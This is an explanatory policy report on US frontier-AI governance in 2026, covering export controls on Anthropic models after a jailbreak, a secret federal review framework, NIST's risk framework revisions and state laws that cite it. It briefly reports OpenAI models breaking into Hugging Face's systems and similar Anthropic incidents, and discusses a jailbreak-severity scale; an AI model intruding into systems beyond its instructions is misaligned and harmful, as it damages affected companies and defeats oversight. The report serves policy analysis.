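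Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was in effect arguing that the technique added little marginal risk, which is the measure NIST's 2025 draft on misuse uses. But the comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. Officials may have worried that the same method would unlock more dangerous abilities, and outsiders cannot judge that without the government's evidence.

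Jeffrey Kessler, who leads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the action at a House hearing in July, saying it was based on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of Commerce handled assessments and named CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, CAISI's view of the safeguards does not explain why Commerce acted. CAISI has apparently not published its findings, so the main public source for them is Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome.

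Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked Commerce for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision, in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability and what criteria Commerce would use to lift the restriction. They requested answers by 26 June, but there does not appear to be a public reply.

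On 26 June, Lutnick allowed named partners to use Mythos 5 again. His letter mentioned an evaluation of "diversion risks", but the passages quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) did not describe how the evaluation was done. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests.

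Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, under conditions reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) criticized the settlement for being negotiated "outside of public view".

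Anthropic concluded that neither companies nor governments had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could discover it.

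Based on Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. An outside expert could use the scale to challenge that score. But the scale has the same weakness as any baseline that companies write for themselves.

The episode also affects how voluntary the June order is. Kessler told lawmakers that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. Yet Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch and still faced the export controls, so other developers could not be sure that a review would protect them from similar controls.

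### The framework after the August deadline

A White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework was "complete by the deadline" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. The official acknowledged this but said an unclassified document was not necessarily one to "broadcast" to everyone.

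On 4 August, officials went over the framework with companies in Washington. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the document, so even those that had seen it were relying largely on memory.

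What the public knows about the contents comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report of 4 August, describes these provisions:

- The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models and does not restrict them after release.
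- During the 30-day review, only some employees may use the model. The model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who has access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

At the meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage covers something close to the product customers will use, but it leaves little time to change the model if testers find a serious problem.

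The timing also leaves a gap before submission, as the framework has no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by a model before its release, according to Axios' September report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model relied on officials' assumption that companies would know when they were making one.

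The White House does not appear to have published a list of participants. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants, but reports of the August meeting also name most of these companies, and they could have attended that briefing without joining.

The evidence that some companies cooperate in practice is stronger. Anthropic publicly promised to give government testers early access and to participate in the clearinghouse. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, then launched it publicly on 9 July. Google reported on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. All of this happened before the framework was complete, so it does not show that any company had formally accepted its terms.

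Secrecy may discourage participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies left out of the briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. Officials had told companies that they would hold a public event to promote it later in August. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described uncertainty over which models it covered and who could read it. The White House does not appear to have released it since.

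### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, the White House and six companies announced another voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised internal controls and independent audits, and Mascellino reports that they also promised oversight by company boards (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

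The promise of independent audits is the main change for risk assessment, since Executive Order 14409 gives no role to private auditors. Auditors need criteria, but the NSA's threshold is classified, the review framework is unpublished, and NIST's misuse guidance is still a draft. If auditors and companies choose the criteria themselves, audits of similar models may not be comparable. Outsiders also have no legal means of enforcing a "morally binding" promise.

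The administration created a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026. The force does not appear to have published any criteria or test results that an outside assessor could use.

### Necessary work or private rules?

The events of 2026 support the view that some of this risk work is necessary whoever governs. Trump had called earlier AI policies barriers to innovation and had no political reason to revive Biden's. But his administration extended testing agreements to three more large developers, asked for access to models before release, and placed a harsher restriction on one company than anything the 2023 order had required of developers. The most likely reason is that models had become good enough at hacking for officials to see a direct threat.

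The return of federal review is better evidence for testing cyber abilities than for the 2023 program as a whole. The new order has no counterpart to that program's assessments of biological and chemical risks, although NIST's center still works on them. Officials also had other reasons to want early access. The order calls for giving agencies and infrastructure operators advanced models for their own defense, and Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June has a similar aim. The government would have asked for some of the same things if it had mainly wanted to use the models.

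Critics with different politics focused on the lack of public rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, later reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute expected the result to be "more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, objected in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work".

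Test results are secret, but companies' reports under the 2023 order were also confidential. The larger loss is that outsiders can no longer see the criteria. Commerce published its proposed thresholds in 2024, so anyone could work out whether a model was covered or argue that the threshold was wrong. Outsiders can do neither with the NSA's threshold because they cannot see it.

The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which flaws officials worried about. Those risks do not explain why the White House also withholds the procedure for a review and the grounds for choosing trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler measure, based on computing power or capabilities,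 so that developers know whether to expect a review.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) addresses a related weakness in the review, which is that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearances independently assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Independent assessors could catch mistakes without exposing the tests, though they would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days. Without some public criteria, an auditor could not look up what a model's federal review had covered.

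## Statutes behind federal guidance and laws that cite it

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to write its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Trump could not end that statute by revoking the 2023 order. Congress gave NIST no such specific instruction to write the misuse guidance, which is still a draft. The 2020 act did not stop the White House from telling NIST in July 2025 to remove several subjects from the framework, and NIST was still working on the revision in August 2026.

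### A framework that Congress ordered

According to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, the 2020 act added section 278h–1 to title 15 of the US Code. That section requires NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and to update it periodically. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* reports that the work took 18 months and that more than 240 organizations contributed.

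NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) covers AI of every kind in every industry, unlike the misuse guidance, which covers only the most capable models. It describes what makes a system trustworthy, including safety, security, transparency, privacy and the management of harmful bias, and sorts an organization's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose a bank wants a model to screen loan applications. Under "govern", it decides who is responsible for the model and what its rules are. Under "map", it identifies how staff will use the model and whom a mistake would hurt. Under "measure", it tests how often the model is wrong and whether it errs more often for some groups of applicants. Under "manage", it decides which problems to fix first and whether to use the model at all. NIST did not set an acceptable error rate, so two banks could follow the framework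 and reach different decisions.

The framework's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, came instead from Biden's 2023 order, which told NIST to write it. NIST published the final version on 26 July 2024. The profile applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, false answers that a model presents as fact, harmful bias, environmental damage, and threats to "information integrity" such as misinformation. For each risk, NIST suggested actions under the framework's four functions.

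Revocation removed the instruction behind the profile, but NIST kept the document. The agency's main page on its *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the profile in June 2026. One possible reason is that the profile supplements a framework that Congress requires. Another is that NIST had already finished it, so keeping it took no further decision. Neither reason guarantees that a document will survive. The Patent Office had also finished its guidance on inventors who use AI, but withdrew it anyway. The misuse guidance arguably had some support from the 2020 act too, since the institute had cited the act, but the guidance was unfinished when the order was revoked. With so few documents to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of the statute from the effect of having a final text.

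### The instruction to remove topics

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to NIST. As a policy document, the plan has no legal force of its own. But NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary answers to the president, and the 2020 act does not stop NIST from rewriting its own framework.

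The act does set one limit by requiring NIST to define common aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness and bias. Misinformation and climate change are not on the act's list. NIST could therefore delete the phrase "diversity, equity, and inclusion" more easily than it could drop the subject of biased systems.

The revision's effect will depend on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. The instruction clearly covers GOVERN 3, a category of the framework that recommends prioritizing diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks. It is less clear whether the instruction also covers the framework's warning that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes", or its references to environmental harm. NIST would delete a few passages if it read the instruction narrowly, and the bank in the example would still test whether its model made more mistakes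 about some groups. If NIST read it broadly, an auditor who asked for that test could no longer cite the federal framework as justification.

As of December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published the revised framework. On 21 August, 394 days after the Action Plan came out, its resource site still carried the text of 1.0, with a notice that a new version was "in progress". The framework has kept its name. The visible changes so far are the notices about the revision and a proposed profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, for which NIST released a concept note on 7 April 2026.

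The Action Plan's instruction mentions only the framework, but it also creates a problem for the AI 600-1 profile. If NIST removes misinformation from the framework and leaves the profile alone, the profile will still include guidance for organizations on managing a risk that the framework no longer mentions. If NIST revises both, the changes will affect any law that cites the current profile, including one in Texas.

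### Fixed and moving references in practice

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its instructions during training or testing. The practices build on version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and revision 3 of its guide to incident response. Because the document names specific versions, a company that follows the practices knows which texts they refer to, even if NIST later revises both.

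NIST warns that the web pages containing the text of AI RMF 1.0 may change as new versions come out, so a link to them may later lead to different wording. An auditor who wants to cite the 2023 wording should cite the downloadable document with its version number.

Legislators face a harder choice, because a statute's reference to federal guidance can determine whether a company pays a penalty. Texas, Colorado and California have each handled these references differently, and none now relies on a fixed reference.

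#### Texas: the most recent version

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* gives companies several defenses. One protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, but only if it also "substantially complies with the most recent version of" AI 600-1 or follows "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" for AI.

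Most of the act's bans on private companies apply only to intentional conduct, such as building a system meant to encourage suicide or crime. A company is unlikely to need a review to discover harm it intended, so the defense matters more for duties that a company can breach unintentionally. For example, health care providers must tell patients when the patients are interacting with AI in connection with their treatment. A hospital's internal review might find that one department never gave this notice. The attorney general must give the hospital 60 days to correct the violation before suing. If the hospital doesn't correct it, it could owe $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable, and far more for others. The defense would let the hospital avoid liability.

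A revision of AI 600-1 would change the terms of this defense without a vote in Texas. If NIST deleted the material on information integrity, companies could stop following it and keep their protection. A hospital that kept following the longer 2024 text would probably be protected too, since it would be doing more than the new version recommended. New recommendations would be riskier for companies, because the act has no transition period and doesn't specify whether a defendant must follow the version current at the time of the violation, the review or the trial. The word "substantially" gives a court some room to excuse a company that was still adopting them.

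If NIST withdrew the profile without replacing it, a defendant could argue that the 2024 text was still the latest version NIST had published, because the act does not require NIST to keep endorsing it. The attorney general could reply that legislators meant current guidance. A company could avoid the dispute by switching to another recognized framework.

Renaming is a more immediate possibility, given the September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence". The act cites the profile by its full title, which contains "artificial intelligence" twice. NIST has already renumbered the new draft of its guide to attacks on AI systems. If it reissued AI 600-1 with a new title and number, a court would have to decide whether the result was a new version of the profile or a different document. NIST could prevent this problem by stating in one sentence of the new edition which document it replaces.

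#### Colorado: from a NIST framework to none

Colorado's 2024 AI law tied a company's duties to federal guidance more closely. It required businesses that used AI for important decisions about people to take "reasonable care". According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), they could demonstrate this by maintaining a risk management program consistent with the AI RMF. The bill as introduced, Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024), also offered a defense to companies that followed a recognized framework "that the bill or the attorney general designates". Under this approach, the attorney general could designate another framework if NIST withdrew one or changed it in a way the state disliked.

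On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which does not cite NIST and puts the duties in the statute itself. A developer must give its business customers "a general statement describing the intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses" of its product, along with the product's known limitations and the kinds of data used to train it. A business that uses such a product must tell people that it does, explain an unfavorable decision within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Complying with the law "does not constitute a defense" to a claim under any other law.

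NIST cannot change these duties by revising its framework. Colorado's attorney general must instead adopt rules by 1 January 2027 that supply the detail on explanations and human review. Before adopting or changing these rules, the attorney general must give public notice, accept written comments and hold at least one public hearing. NIST can revise voluntary guidance with much less procedure, so companies in Colorado will get more warning of a change than those relying on the Texas defense.

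The new law does contain a moving reference to a binding federal regulation. It exempts work done to comply with the Federal Trade Commission's rule on detecting identity theft, "as amended". This is safer than a moving reference to guidance, because the commission normally has to propose a change publicly and consider comments before amending the rule.

Colorado dropped its reference to the NIST framework because it repealed the duty of reasonable care that the framework was used to measure, not because of anything NIST had done. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that legislators adopted a working group's proposal almost word for word, which also removed annual impact assessments and the risk management program. A federal document can therefore lose legal force in a state while keeping its official standing. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027,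 though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

#### California: standards in general

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, refers to standards in general and does not name a particular NIST document. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

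This duty would remain if NIST withdrew or renamed one of its documents, because it requires so little. A developer could cite a different standard or explain how it still used the old one. If its published framework named AI RMF 1.0 specifically, the developer would be bound to that version until it changed the framework. Two developers could comply using different standards, so an auditor could not compare their safety work just by knowing that both complied. It is also uncertain whether a public draft such as NIST's misuse guidance counts as a national standard.

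The table sets out how each approach would respond to a change at NIST.

| Wording | NIST revises the document | NIST withdraws it | NIST renames it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dated version | No change in the duty or defense | The old text still applies, if people can find it | No effect |
| Most recent version (Texas) | The defense follows the new text | Unclear, but companies can use another recognized framework | Someone must show that the new document continues the old one |
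| Framework chosen by a state official (Colorado's 2024 bill) | The official can accept the revision or choose another framework | The official can choose another | The official can update the name |
| Standards in general (California) | Each developer decides how to respond | Developers can cite other standards | Little effect |
| No federal guidance (Colorado from 2027) | No effect | No effect | No effect |

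A moving reference also raises a question about democratic control, because it lets a federal agency change what a state law means. This is easier to accept in Texas, where the reference gives companies an optional defense, than in a law that requires everyone to follow the latest NIST text. A fixed reference avoids the problem, but legislators must then amend the law whenever they want companies to use something newer, and the delay can be serious for AI. NIST released version 1.0 of its framework less than two months after ChatGPT became public, so a law tied to that version would point companies to advice written before most of them had used such a tool.

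### Bills to put the institute into law

Unlike the AI RMF, NIST's testing center has no statute behind it, so a commerce secretary could close it. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the center a statutory basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports the bill's main terms.

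The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 through 2032, a total of $120 million. Congress had provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The center would get the authorized money only if Congress also included it in later spending laws. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. At $250,000 per employee, $20 million would pay for 80 people and $100 million for 400, excluding any spending on computing. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money and promised to work on the amount.

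The bill would also rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, this would be the center's fourth name in its first few years, and it would take precedence over CAISSI because the president's order on "super intelligence" applies only as far as the law permits.

On the same day, the committee approved other bills that would give NIST specific tasks. One would have NIST support research and standards for determining where digital content came from, a subject removed from the AI Safety Institute's remit when the institute became CAISI. Another would create a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems. The committee also voted 29–0 to put the National AI Research Resource into law. This program, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, began as a pilot in 2024 under Biden's AI order. Both parties on the committee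 thus supported keeping some of that order's work.

Three weeks earlier, on 4 June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a discussion draft of a broader proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft is 269 pages long, and two more members from each party joined them in releasing it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, reported that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner and that news of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model prompted Trahan to act.

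The draft would write the center into law and have it write voluntary guidelines and evaluate AI systems, according to MeriTalk. It would also place duties directly on developers of the most advanced models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists requirements on transparency, serious safety incident reports and whistleblower protection, along with provisions for independent organizations to verify developers' work. These organizations would need criteria, which could give the center's guidelines much more influence than they have now.

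In exchange, the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, which could suspend at least part of California's SB 53. The Texas act covers both developing and using AI, so some of it might stay in force. A federal law meant to strengthen NIST's center could therefore suspend some of the state laws that give companies a reason to follow recognized standards.

Both proposals would make the center harder to close, and the committee's bill also addresses the center's budget. As reported, neither would specify what the guidance must contain. The center could meet a general duty to write voluntary guidelines by publishing more advice on benchmarks, without ever returning to the misuse guidance or its recommendations on delaying a release. Congress could require guidance on a named subject by a certain date, as it did with the AI RMF. Even then, an administration could press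 NIST to change the text, as the Action Plan's instruction shows.

The committee's bill has advanced further than the draft act, which its sponsors released for comment before formally introducing it. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026. If the House and Senate do not pass a bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again in the next one. The narrower bill has the easier path, judging by the unanimous vote. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft act the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. The White House had also been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

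### How to make guidance last

Supporters of legislation think the main weakness is the lack of a statute. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes Obernolte and Trahan as arguing that AI policy can be "built to last" only if both parties write it. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* similarly argues that without a clear statutory framework, neither governments nor developers can be sure how to manage advanced systems. The history of the AI RMF partly supports them, because NIST has a continuing duty to maintain that framework that no president can remove by order.

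The best objection to relying on a statute is that Congress secured the framework's existence, but the White House could still tell NIST which subjects to remove. A statute also doesn't protect against Congress itself, which dismantled the Homeland Security office behind the CBRN report even though that office was in the US Code. Legislators could address the first problem by protecting the revision process as well as the document, for example by requiring NIST to publish a draft of any revision, explain what it had deleted and keep every earlier version online. An administration could still change the text, but outsiders would see the changes and could argue against them.

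Others would put less weight on a document's legal status and more on whether people find it useful. NIST's guidance has always depended on being useful, because companies are free to ignore it. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes the AI RMF as non-binding, yet the framework became important enough for Colorado to build a legal duty around it. A bank that has organized its reviews around version 1.0 can keep testing for bias even if NIST deletes a paragraph about it. Wide use also gives more people a reason to object if an agency damages the document.

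However, adoption does more to preserve a text than to keep it up to date. If companies disagree with a revision, some may stay with version 1.0 while others move to the new one, and they will no longer share a baseline. Users of the old version also have no authority to correct it. Support from groups with different interests was not enough to get the misuse guidance finalized, because only NIST could finalize it. It is also hard to tell how much of the AI RMF's adoption came from its quality and how much from laws that rewarded companies for following it.

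A third option is to take baselines from international standards bodies or other organizations outside government. No president can order the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to delete a topic, and its standards have a year in their titles, so a law can easily cite a fixed version. NIST already draws on such work in AI RMF 1.0, which adapts its definition of an AI system from a 2019 OECD recommendation and a 2022 standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Texas accepts internationally recognized frameworks as an alternative to NIST's profile, so companies there could switch to one without new legislation.

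This option works less well for the most dangerous capabilities. An international committee cannot easily use classified knowledge about nuclear weapons or unpublished software flaws, and its members' governments might not want to share it with one another. Politics would still play a part, since CAISI's tasks include making sure that the United States dominates international AI standards. Companies also supply many of the experts on such committees, so developers would again help set the criteria for their own assessments. ISO charges for most of its standards, while NIST's are free, so a small auditor or a member of the public might have to buy the text before checking a company's claims.
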